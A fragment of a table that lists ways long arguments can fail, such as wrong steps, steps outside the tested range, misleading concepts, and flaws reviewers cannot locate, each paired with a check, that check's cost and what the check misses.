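| Many steps are wrong | Expert review of a random sample | Grows with the size of the sample | A single flaw, which 100 checks in 1,000 find 10% of the time |
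| The argument leaves the tested range | Tests at each point of use | A full list of uses and a new test for each | Cases that nobody can test, or test safely |
| The argument leaves the tested range | Range conditions on every step | Extra writing, then a cheap comparison | Wrong conditions, and factors nobody thought to include |
| The concept permits a bad inference | Rewriting key steps without it | Expert time for each step | Doubt about whether the meaning is the same, and steps with no short version |
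| An error lies somewhere in a long stretch | Predictions from intermediate conclusions | One observation or experiment for each | Lucky successes, and all later steps |
| Reviewers cannot follow the argument or locate its flaw | A second derivation without the concept | Up to as much as the first argument | Shared assumptions, and conclusions with no second route |
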